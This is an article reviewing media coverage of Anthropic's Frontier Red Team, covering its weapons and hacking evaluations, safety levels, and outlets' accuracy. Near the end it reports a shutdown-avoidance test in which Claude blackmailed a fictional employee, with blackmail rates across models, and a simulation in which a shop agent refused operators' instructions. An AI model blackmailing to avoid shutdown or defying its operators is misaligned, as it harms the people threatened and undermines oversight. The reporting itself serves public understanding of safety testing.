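# Media coverage of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

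## The team and the first reports from inside its tests

The Frontier Red Team is a research group at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. It tests whether each new Claude model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether the model could do dangerous work with little human direction. The team also has the unusual duty of telling the public what it finds. Since late 2024, the Wall Street Journal, Axios, Fortune, CBS's *60 Minutes* and TIME have run reports on the team. Journalists depend on Anthropic for access to the tests, so readers have to weigh both the danger and the reliability of a company describing the dangers of its own product.

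The term "red team" comes from security work, where it means a group that plays the attacker to find holes in its own organization's defenses. Anthropic, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), used it for adversarial testing of AI models, including tests for abilities that matter to national security. In *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, a feature for Fortune, Goldman (2025) reported the team leader Logan Graham's explanation that his team is meant to protect outsiders from the company's products, whereas a traditional red team protects a company from outsiders. Graham's team aims to do this by learning what a model can do before that ability becomes dangerous.

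According to the CV he gave Congress in December 2025, Graham began leading the team in November 2022, shortly after two years as an adviser to the British prime minister. The team had 11 people when Sam Schechner profiled it for the Wall Street Journal in December 2024. By September 2025, Goldman reported, it had about 15, including a bioengineering expert and three physicists. Graham lists the same number in his CV, plus dozens of outside contractors. The team is part of Anthropic's policy division, while the company's other safety teams report to its technical leadership.

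### How a test becomes a safety level

The team's basic tool is the eval, a test that measures whether a model can do a particular, often dangerous, task. Some evals are sets of questions. One has 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts grade the model's answers against those of novices, people with relevant degrees and people with doctorates in the field. Other evals give the model a computer and a job to finish. The fullest early account of the methods is Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a technical document that the company published with the model in February 2025. The team ran many of the tests on a version of Claude without its trained-in refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

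The evals cover three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cybersecurity, and autonomy. The team's own CBRN testing is mostly in biology. Anthropic ran no dedicated chemical evals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, which shares only high-level results with the company. For cybersecurity, the team gave the model puzzles like those in capture-the-flag contests, where entrants break into practice systems to find hidden codes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy puzzles and 4 of 13 medium ones. The autonomy tests measure how well a model can carry out long tasks without human direction. They included 42 programming problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved 23 percent of these on average, below the warning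 line of 50 percent.

Anthropic sets such thresholds in advance and uses them mostly to rule out dangerous abilities. If a model fails a hard test, the team can be fairly sure that it lacks the ability in question. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since a written exam leaves out much of what an attack would require, but the company can no longer dismiss the possibility.

Anthropic uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In September 2023 it released its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. The policy sorts those measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. At the time of the first press reports, every Claude model was at ASL-2. ASL-3, the next level, adds tighter protection against model theft and filters that block answers about weapons.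 A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for CBRN weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use one.

The Frontier Red Team wrote a report on its findings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A separate group at Anthropic, the Alignment Stress Testing team, then reviewed and criticized the report. The report and the critique went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive, who chose the level.

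### The Wall Street Journal's profile

Schechner's profile, "Their Job Is to Push Computers Toward AI Doom", introduced this system to general readers. It centers on a round of tests in October 2024, when the team put thousands of questions to a new Claude model. Despite the headline, the story describes a small group waiting for test scores, which arrived as messages on Slack, the office chat service. The scores did not call for stricter safeguards, so the model stayed at ASL-2.

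The Wall Street Journal presented the work as a paradox. Its summary of *How Anthropic Pushes AI to Its Limits in the Name of Safety* (2024), a short podcast on the profile, says the team tries to make AI safer "by asking it to do dangerous things" and mentions fears that bad actors will use the models to take over computers or create bioweapons. The summary describes the method accurately but gives listeners little sense of how close the models were to doing either.

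The profile looks more closely at who decides whether an AI is capable of grave harm, and its introduction points out that companies largely decide this for their own AI. Schechner dryly summarized the October verdict as "Surprise! Company says that its product is safe" when he returned to the point in a longer episode of the Journal's podcast on January 14, 2025.

The doubt is fair, and Anthropic's later documents only partly resolve it. The people who decided Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safety level, from the testers to the chief executive, all worked for the company. Staff of the consulting firm Deloitte graded some of the biology tests and questioned the model themselves, and government AI institutes in the United States and Britain examined it before release. These outsiders supplied evidence but had no vote. Anthropic also keeps some of its CBRN thresholds and results secret because it considers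 them sensitive, and it shows the full assessment only to its testing partners, so newspaper readers could check the verdict only in part.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a more basic objection, telling the Journal that there is no "method of safely and effectively testing these kinds of systems". Goldman later quoted the remark. Having an independent body run the same evals would reduce Schechner's worry but not Russell's, which concerns the evals themselves.

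### A hotel room in Santa Clara

A much more dramatic account of the team at work appeared in March 2026 in "The Most Disruptive Company in the World", a TIME (2026) cover story by Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo. It opens in February 2025. Five members of the Frontier Red Team are at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they hear that a controlled trial has indicated that a forthcoming Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They sprint to a hotel room, turn a bed on its side to use as a desk, and go through the results. Hours later they still do not know whether the model is safe. Anthropic holds back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 10 days, until, as Booth and Perrigo put it, they are certain. Graham remembers the episode more lightly, as "a fun and interesting day."

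No reporter was in the room. Booth and Perrigo wrote about the event roughly a year later, and Graham is the only participant they quote on it. The magazine had spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth counts nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers, and thanks two fact-checkers and an Anthropic employee who provided "deep access". The TIME article discloses that the magazine's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic. The scene is the company's recollection of its own good conduct. None of this makes it doubtful, but the documents from 2025 are the best check on it.

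The controlled trial was very probably one of two in the Claude 3.7 system card. Both measured uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only the internet, while another group also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic ran one trial with its own employees and the other with people recruited through a contractor, Sepal AI.

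| Participants | Average score, internet only | Average score, with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited through Sepal AI | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% |
| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% |

Anthropic put the overall uplift at about 2.1-fold. For example, if people with only the internet scored 20 out of 100 for their plans, people who also had Claude would score 42. The ratio compares scores for written plans, so it does not mean that Claude doubled anyone's chance of making a weapon.

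The 2.1-fold uplift was below 2.8-fold, the most that Anthropic had estimated would keep the risk acceptable in a realistic trial. It had estimated that fivefold or more would add significant risk. Anthropic applied similar limits to these paper exercises as a precaution, but the control groups scored around 25 percent, so a fivefold gain would have required scores above 100 percent. It had also registered in advance that an average of 80 percent in the group with Claude would indicate ASL-3 capability, while scores under 50 percent would suggest several key steps were wrong. The actual averages, 50 and 57 percent, fell between those thresholds. In a separate eval, Claude worked through the stages of acquiring a virus and scored 69.7 percent, where less than 50 would have ruled ASL-3 out and more than 80 would have ruled it in. Inconclusive results like these would explain why an afternoon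 with a laptop did not settle the matter.

Other findings were more reassuring. No participant in either trial, with or without Claude, produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. One Anthropic employee scored 91 percent, but even the best plan written with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. The model beat the experts on 17 of the 33 weapons questions, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. In the uplift trials, it performed about as well as the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so much of any concern about the results also applied to a model the public had been using since the autumn.

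The trials were also small, which partly explains the wide margins in the table. Anthropic did not repeat them on the final version of the model, relying instead on automated tests to confirm that it resembled the earlier version participants had used. Even so, this was more than its competitors had made public. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. The trial it lists, from the Claude generation after 3.7, had groups of 8 to 10 people.

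Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2, judging it "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold. The system card mentions neither the hotel room nor the 10-day delay that TIME reported, but it partly matches TIME's story. Anthropic wrote that the first results had shown "complex patterns", so the red team and its internal critics went through several extra rounds of argument before the decision. TIME added to the public record that the uncertainty delayed the company in the middle of a commercial race.

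The word "certain" fits the record less well, because Anthropic was confident enough to release the model under its existing rules but listed open questions alongside its verdict. It did not know how uplift on a written test would carry over to the real world, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. It was also speeding up work on extra filters, and it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

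The opening scene usefully shows that safety decisions at an AI company can depend on ambiguous evidence and a few tired people. It leaves out that the participants were employees and contractors writing plans on paper, and that every plan was seriously flawed. The team feared the trial might mean that the model "could help terrorists make biological weapons". After the extra rounds of review, Anthropic found that the model gave novices some help, but not enough to get them to a working weapon.

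Within weeks, Anthropic told the public much the same in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), a post dated March 19 that covers a year of testing across four model releases. The post describes "early warning" signs of rapid progress in dual-use abilities, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends. In a year, Claude had gone from trailing expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to comfortably beating them, and its hacking had risen from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate. But overall, Anthropic judged that current models did not pose what it would consider a substantially elevated risk to national security. In biology, it wrote, they could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical steps. Anthropic also wrote that the team's work "helps us move faster, not slower", which seems at odds with the story of the delayed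 release. It reasoned that a company with its tests and thresholds ready in advance can push ahead with more confidence.

The warning about the next model proved right. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, released that May, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out uplift at the ASL-3 level, and it put the model under ASL-3 safeguards. By 2026 the debate had moved to a higher threshold, whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR, in an outside review, noted that most of that conclusion still rested on tests that depend heavily on human judgment.

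Anthropic has since changed the promise behind the 10-day delay too. When the five testers were in Santa Clara, the Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development if it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in late February 2026, as TIME first reported. Under the new version, it promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it had been "naive" to expect bright lines between danger and safety. The biology results of February 2025 illustrate the problem, since several fell between the lines Anthropic had drawn beforehand.

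## Axios and Fortune in 2025: hacking contests and the question of reputation

In the summer of 2025, reporters turned from the team's biology tests to its work on hacking, as the team prepared to give its first talk at DEF CON, a hacker convention held every August in Las Vegas. Keane Lucas, a former Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, was to give the talk, and Axios previewed his results on August 5. Fortune published a long profile of the team on September 4, in which it asked what the team does for Anthropic itself.

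### The Axios exclusive

Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* reports that Lucas entered Claude in PicoCTF, a capture-the-flag contest for school and college students, on a whim. He was in a hotel in March when he noticed that the contest had started. He pasted the first challenge into the ordinary Claude chat window and downloaded a tool that the model needed, and Claude solved the problem at once. It finished in the top 3 percent. Lucas started another contest late because he was moving a couch, but Claude solved 11 of the 20 challenges in 10 minutes and five more in the next 10, which put it in fourth place.

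Axios also described failures. In a contest about defending a network, one server showed every visitor an animation of fish swimming across the screen. A person can stop it by pressing two keys, but Claude "just gets amnesia", Lucas said. *Claude Does Cyber Competitions*, which the team published the same month, explains why. The fish filled the model's working memory, the system summarized that memory for a new copy of Claude, and the new copy lost track of the login attempt. In the Hack the Box contest, which matched AI teams against human ones, every AI team got stuck on the last challenge.

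The write-up covers seven contests, and its results are more mixed than the Axios story suggests.

| Contest in 2025 | Claude's result | In the Axios story |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate cyber defense, western qualifier | 10th of 28 | No |
| PicoCTF | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 challenges solved | Yes, as "top 3%" |
| Hack the Box, AI against humans | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 solved | Yes, without the final place |
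| Collegiate cyber defense, western final | 6th of 9 | Only the fish |
| PlaidCTF | Nothing solved | No |
| DEF CON qualifier | Nothing solved | No |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 solved | No |

Claude scored zero in PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's own competition, the two contests that Anthropic ranks among the most challenging. The qualifier took place a few months before Lucas spoke at DEF CON. About 70 percent of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's result there is less poor than it looks. Still, the zeros are hard to reconcile with Axios' statement that AI agents across the industry already work at "near-expert levels" of offensive hacking. Axios supported that statement with other evidence, including a startup's system that had topped a public ranking of bug hunters.

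Nearly 4,000 of the PicoCTF teams never solved a challenge, and among those that solved at least one, Claude was in the top 5 percent. The contest with the couch was evidently Hack the Box. Axios wrote that Claude could have reached first place at one point if Lucas had not been a few minutes late. He was 32 minutes late, by Anthropic's account, and if Claude had started on time, it would have kept up with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes before finishing 22nd.

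Axios also wrote that Claude succeeded with "little-to-no effort" from people. This is fair for the contest itself, since Claude worked through the Hack the Box challenges while Lucas carried boxes, but it leaves out the preparation. The abstract for Lucas' talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, mentions "building specialized tooling harnesses", meaning software that lets the model read challenges, run programs and submit answers. In PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher was pasting problems into the chat window, as in Axios' opening anecdote. It did far better once it had a computer with standard hacking tools.

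The omissions are probably due partly to the story being an exclusive. Axios disclosed that Anthropic had previewed the experiment to it exclusively. An exclusive gives the outlet news that its rivals lack and gives the company prominent coverage at a time of its choosing, before outsiders can examine the results. Judging by its quotations, Axios interviewed only Lucas and Graham for the story. The arrangement was not unusual. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), the newsletter that led with the story, also carried two exclusives about well-known security experts taking new jobs.

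Anthropic's own write-up discloses both zeros and says that Claude trailed the best human teams on the hardest problems. A week after the Axios exclusive, Goldman (2025) told Fortune's readers in *Hacker, bodyguard, target*, a newsletter written from the conferences in Las Vegas, that Claude had "lagged badly on the hardest problems". ObserveNow's *Anthropic’s Claude Outperforms Humans in Cybersecurity Red Team Challenges* still repeated Axios's account, with credit, and described PicoCTF, a contest for students, as one of several "elite red-team contests".

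Axios closed with Graham's forecast that models would very soon get "a lot, lot better at cybersecurity tasks", so defenders should start using them. His forecast proved correct the following spring with Claude Mythos. By then contest organizers were designing challenges to be harder for models. In *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), a contestant reports that the organizers had worked hard to keep Claude Opus and Mythos from solving the challenges easily. The Axios story's main warning was therefore sound, although the story made Claude look better than it was in 2025.

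### What the team does for the company

The headline of Goldman's Fortune profile says that the team is also "burnishing the company's reputation for safety". The timing made this point somewhat more persuasive, as Anthropic announced the same week that it had raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation.

Goldman begins by noting that Anthropic had placed the team in its policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep similar teams closer to their technical staff. Clark called this a "very intentional decision" and said the team produces evidence for both the company's choices and the public debate. Graham said he knew of no other team with an explicit duty to find such risks quickly and tell the world about them. The team had just started a blog for policymakers, civil society and other researchers. It covered subjects from attacks on computer networks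 to a shop run by Claude.

Goldman concludes that the team probes for risks, informs the public about them and serves as "a kind of marketing tool". The marketing is aimed more at Washington than at ordinary users. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defense technology executive, argued that companies known for safety and transparency earn credibility with regulators and help write the rules. In her view, that credibility also determines which companies get the most valuable government work. Anthropic was pursuing such work at the time, and in July it had set up an advisory council that included former senators and senior defense officials.

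Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, said that a red team's place in a company shapes its incentives, and that putting Anthropic's team under policy treats catastrophic risk as a political and reputational matter as well as a technical one. She thought this probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, but also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy".

Neither Anderson nor Weedon alleged that the placement had changed a test result. The contest write-up is modest evidence that it had not, since a team that only wanted to frighten officials would have had little reason to publish two scores of zero. Weedon's concern applies more naturally to the choice of which results to promote, since the top 3 percent finish was in the exclusive while the zeros were on the blog.

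Clark conceded part of the argument. He said the team exists to give everyone better information about AI's risks and to encourage others to work on them. He also expected this to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems", though he described safety as the main purpose. Graham said the team takes the risks seriously so that it can find the fastest way to reduce them, and that he wants people to see a bright future without walking into it blindly. He was describing motives, which Weedon had not questioned. Graham also told Goldman that people who join the team are probably more convinced than most that AI will keep improving. People with that conviction could sincerely overrate a danger, whatever division they worked in.

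SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* reported in March 2026 that the team was joining the new Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads as head of public benefit. Sarah Heck took over the public policy team, which handles subjects such as export controls. The red team is now separate from the staff who argue for the company's positions, but it still answers to Clark, and the institute has the same duty to tell the public what it learns.

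### The critics on both sides

Goldman also quotes people who object to Anthropic's approach to safety more broadly. Few of them were talking about the Frontier Red Team.

Yann LeCun, then a chief scientist at Meta, thought that catastrophic risks were overblown and that current models were "dumber than a cat". The remark had already given a WSJ podcast episode its title in October 2024, *Why One AI Godfather Says AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, and was not a response to the team's results. But it bears on the team's premise, because a model that unintelligent would not need elaborate tests for dangerous abilities.

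Goldman writes that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to "control the entire industry" and of regulatory capture, or using fear to win rules that would favor Anthropic over its rivals. Earlier reports attribute these words differently. Lichtenberg (2025), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, attributes "regulatory capture" to an Nvidia spokesperson and the phrase about controlling the industry to Amodei, who was describing a view he rejects. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang, asked about Amodei's forecast of job losses at a press briefing in June, said Amodei believes that "AI is so scary that only they should do it".

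Amodei called that view "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Anthropic added that he had never claimed that only his company could build AI safely, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. This answers the claim about a monopoly on safety better than the one about regulatory capture, since a rule that covers every company can still burden some more than others. Nvidia had its own interest in the dispute, because Anthropic had urged the White House in March to tighten export controls on chips, including Nvidia's H20. Neither company's commercial interest determines whether a given test result is correct.

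A third group of critics, whom Goldman does not name, would put present harms first, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or repeat racial and gender stereotypes. A separate safeguards team at Anthropic works on some of those harms. This complaint is about the company's priorities, and it would stand even if the Frontier Red Team's results were entirely correct. Others faulted Anthropic for secrecy, which does affect the tests because outsiders cannot check results that the company does not share.

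Other critics thought that Anthropic was doing too little. Russell's objection to the evals is the only quotation in this group that directly addresses the team's methods. Goldman also cites assessments of the leading AI companies as a whole by two nonprofits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. The phrase "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety" comes from the summary of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded seven companies and was most critical of their plans for keeping AI under human control. Russell sat on the index's review panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

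Fortune did not report that Anthropic had come first in that index, though with only a C+. News Sniffer's copy of a July 2025 news story, *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*, gives the grade and shows that SaferAI also used the word "unacceptable" for the companies' general approach. The ranking held in the next edition. In December, Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places, with grades of C+ or C.

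### What ASL-3 meant for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, the team's tests led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, making it the first model at that level. This was the team's most consequential result. Goldman correctly quotes the company's description of this as a "precautionary and provisional action", but makes her clearest technical error in saying that the designation means the model significantly improves a user's ability to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

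Goldman's wording closely follows the definition of the ASL-3 threshold, but Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 crossed it. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". Anthropic explained in a shorter statement that its policy applies the stricter safeguards both to a model that has crossed the threshold and to one that the company cannot yet place far enough below it. Opus 4 was in the second group, and Anthropic said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

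Anthropic had reason to be cautious. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any other model they had examined. But Anthropic had also decided, soon after releasing 3.7 Sonnet, to put its next top model under the new safeguards even if it had not established that they were needed, partly to practice running them.

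The profile also says the safeguards blocked questions that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. At launch, the new filters covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them.

It is easy to confuse "we cannot rule it out" with "it can." A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" by the same distinction, even though the post appeared on a forum whose readers follow AI safety closely. In this case, the confusion made the model sound more dangerous than the company had said it was.

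### Clark's forecast and LeCun's cat

Clark told Goldman that Anthropic expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027", and said the forecast came from the kind of tests the red team runs. He said that scores on the team's hardest hacking tasks kept rising. Anthropic had never published those tasks, so readers could not check the trend, but Clark said this also meant that no one could have gamed the tasks.

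Anthropic had included the forecast in its March 2025 advice to the White House, crediting it to an essay by Amodei. The company defined "powerful AI" as a system that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any computer interface that a remote worker can, work alone on complex tasks for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

By December 2026 the forecast looks much better than it did to skeptics in 2025, though AI has not clearly met the whole definition. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Marcus (2026) called the result amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but stressed that Alpöge had guided the model extensively over months. In an October speech at a meeting of the International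 Monetary Fund, published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) pointed to the first signs of AI doing frontier science and said that systems could increasingly run laboratory equipment. Amodei's timetable seems to have slipped slightly. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted "only a year or two longer", which points to 2027 or 2028.

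"Dumber than a cat" is no longer a good description of what models can do in mathematics or programming, and LeCun now focuses his argument on the physical world. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he answered the excitement over the Riemann proof by mocking a superintelligence that still cannot drive. He has since left Meta and remains unworried about human extinction. He told Forlini (2026), for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". His view is hard to reconcile with the idea that the red team is a marketing tool, unless, as Anderson suggested, the customers who matter are governments looking for a supplier they can trust.

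### Lin's test

The last outside source Goldman cites is Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University. Lin would judge Anthropic's seriousness by whether it put legitimate national security concerns raised by its own policy team ahead of its business interests. He said that no one could know yet whether it would, and that the answer would depend on who was leading the company when such a conflict arose.

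Amodei and Clark are still at Anthropic, but the evidence since then is mixed. The 10-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done the company little harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Two months later, it withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking ability. That decision is closer to what Lin had in mind, provided that Anthropic lost more in sales than it gained in reputation.

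## The 60 Minutes report of November 2025

On November 16, 2025, about ten weeks after Fortune's profile, CBS's *60 Minutes* featured the Frontier Red Team on national television. Anderson Cooper, a CNN anchor who also reports for the program, visited Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The episode also included reports on President Trump's pardon of the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and on chess boxing, according to Yidio's program listing, *60 Minutes Season 58 Episode 8* (2025).

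Cooper's report covered the whole company, including the red team. In the trailer, *Anthropic*, CBS News said the company had "centered its brand around AI safety and transparency". In the caption to the full video, *Why Anthropic's CEO spends so much time warning of AI's potential dangers*, it added that Dario Amodei gives these warnings "while also racing against competitors to develop advanced AI". CBS raised the suspicion that the warnings are good for business before viewers had seen the report.

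### Who spoke

The written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, quotes Amodei, Graham, the research scientist Joshua Batson and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who tries to teach Claude ethics. All four work for Anthropic. It mentions Amodei's sister Daniela only as one of the colleagues who left OpenAI with him to start the company. An automated summary of the video, Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, mentions critics but names none, and lists no interview with an outside critic or independent tester.

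The earlier profiles drew on more outsiders. Schechner quoted Stuart Russell on whether the tests work at all, and Goldman asked Jen Weedon how the team's place in the policy division affects its incentives. CBS attributed its criticism to "some in Silicon Valley", and Cooper put it to Amodei. CBS's written accounts don't show Cooper asking Graham how reliable the tests are.

Graham also appeared late in the report. In Video Highlight's running order, the red team comes after Amodei has discussed competition, unemployment, the founding of the company and cures for cancer. CBS's article covers the team in five short paragraphs before turning to Batson.

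CBS News wrote that most major AI companies have similar teams, which is true of the testing. But Graham had told Fortune's Goldman that he knew of no other team with an explicit duty to tell the world what it finds. CBS left that duty out, so viewers did not learn that talking to people like Cooper was part of Graham's job.

### Weapons, vaccines and the locked-out owner

Graham said his team focuses especially on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and CBS explained that the team assesses whether Claude could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The acronym makes the team's work sound broader than it was, because that work was mostly in biology.

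CBS's article does not report what the tests found or that they had led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May. Without that information, viewers could have concluded either that Claude was already a weapons expert or that the tests were a formality.

Graham explained dual use clearly. He said the capabilities that let a model help make a biological weapon are "usually the same capabilities that the model could use to help make vaccines". A high score in biology is therefore not evidence of danger by itself, which is one reason to have people write complete plans for acquiring a weapon, as in the trials of early 2025. In the most hopeful part of the program, Amodei told Cooper that AI working with the best scientists might compress a century of medical progress into five or ten years. A model that skilled in biology is also the kind that Graham's team would worry about most.

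Graham gave Cooper a hypothetical example about autonomy. A business owner would like a model to build a company and earn a billion dollars, but would not want to wake up and find that it had "locked you out of the company". He did not claim that Claude had done this or could do it. He said the team's approach was to start measuring such abilities and "run as many weird experiments as possible and see what happens".

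An open-ended experiment has no threshold fixed in advance, unlike the evals that Anthropic uses to set safety levels. It can reveal behavior nobody thought to test for, but it cannot rule out a danger.

### The vending machine

The weird experiment that CBS showed was a shop, which Anthropic calls Project Vend. The program's fullest account of it is a companion article, CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. The red team and Andon Labs, an outside AI safety firm, gave a version of Claude special tools, named it Claudius and put it in charge of the vending machines in Anthropic's offices. Employees in New York, London and San Francisco ask Claudius on Slack for anything from imported candy to tungsten cubes, and they haggle over the price. Claudius finds a supplier and places the order. People review its purchases, help when it gets stuck and put the goods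 in the fridge.

Claudius was a poor shopkeeper. Graham told Cooper that it had "lost quite a bit of money" because employees kept scamming it. One member of his team got $200 out of it by claiming that it had promised him a discount. Customers also complained, and one asked on Slack why 120 grams of Swedish Fish candy had cost $15.

The red team and Andon Labs then gave Claudius a boss, a second AI named Seymour Cash. The two negotiate and agree on a price to offer the employee. Graham presented this as a remedy for the scams, but CBS gave no sales figures from before and after the change, so its audience could not tell how well it worked.

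The incident in the headline happened earlier, in a simulation the developers ran before they deployed Claudius in the offices. The simulated business went 10 days without a sale, and Claudius decided to close it. It then noticed that someone was still charging its account a $2 fee. It drafted an email with an all-caps heading to the FBI's cybercrime division, reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the administrators told it to continue its mission, it refused, saying that "the business is dead" and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

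CBS says plainly that this was a simulation and that the emails to the FBI were never sent. The headline includes the words "in a test", but someone who read only the headline might still think an office vending machine had called the police.

Graham's last example was a hallucination, or false information that a model presents as fact. When an employee asked about an order, Claudius replied that the employee could come down to the eighth floor and recognize Claudius by its blue blazer and red tie. Cooper asked how a program could come to think it wore a tie. Graham said his team was working hard on questions like that, "but we just genuinely don't know".

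The shop gives little reason to fear that an AI will take over a company, since a model that a colleague can talk out of $200 is far from able to earn a billion dollars. The simulation is more relevant than the losses because in it a model misread its situation and then refused an instruction from the people in charge. It stopped working, which is fairly harmless, but the same behavior would matter more in a system that controlled real money.

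Cooper and Graham treated the episode mostly as a joke. Graham said the model "has a sense of moral responsibility", and Cooper suggested adding moral outrage. In its main article, however, CBS described Claude as having "no thoughts or feelings", and it did not explain which description to take literally.

### The blackmail test and the Chinese hackers

After Graham's part, Cooper turned to an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers had made Claude an assistant at a fictional company, SummitBridge, and given it control of an email account. Claude learned from the emails that it was about to be shut down, that only an employee named Kyle could prevent this, and that Kyle was having an affair with a colleague. Claude told Kyle to cancel the shutdown within five minutes or it would send evidence of the affair to the board.

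CBS presented the blackmail test through Batson, whose team studies the activity inside Claude, but earlier versions had already been published. One with an engineer as the victim came out with Claude Opus 4 in May. Fortune (2025) explained then that the testers had left the model only two real options, to accept its replacement or to attempt blackmail. In June, Anthropic published a larger study with an executive as the victim. *Good Models, Bad Choices* reports that the researchers came from Anthropic, University College London, the Mila institute and a training program for AI safety researchers.

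In a newspaper essay excerpted by OODA Loop, Amodei complained of "misleading headlines" in some of the early coverage and stressed that the model had not blackmailed anyone in the real world. CBS avoided this mistake. It called the experiment an extreme stress test "designed to leave Claude with few options" and made clear that Kyle did not exist. Amodei's comparison of the test to putting an airplane in a wind tunnel has a weakness, because engineers know roughly what winds an airplane will meet, whereas nobody knows how often a working AI system would be in Claude's position at SummitBridge.

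CBS also reported Anthropic's statement that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies resorted to blackmail. The statement fits the figures published in June. Anthropic had tested 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios, and Fortune (2025) gave the blackmail rates for five of them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
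| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

These rates show that Claude was not the only model to behave this way. They also depend heavily on the setup, because the researchers had removed easier alternatives to blackmail. CBS added that Anthropic had since made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when the company retested it, but did not say what the changes were. Passing the retest is good news, but it is weaker evidence of how Claude would behave in situations unlike the test.

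Batson offered an explanation for Claude's behavior. When Claude read that it was about to be shut down, his team saw patterns of activity inside the model that they identified as panic. Researchers name such a pattern after the kind of text or situation in which it appears, so the label does not establish that the model felt anything. CBS was suitably cautious in writing that Batson and his colleagues "think they know" why Claude acted as it did. In the vending machine article, CBS used "panicked" more loosely, for a model that had overreacted to a $2 fee, and cited no measurement of its internal activity.

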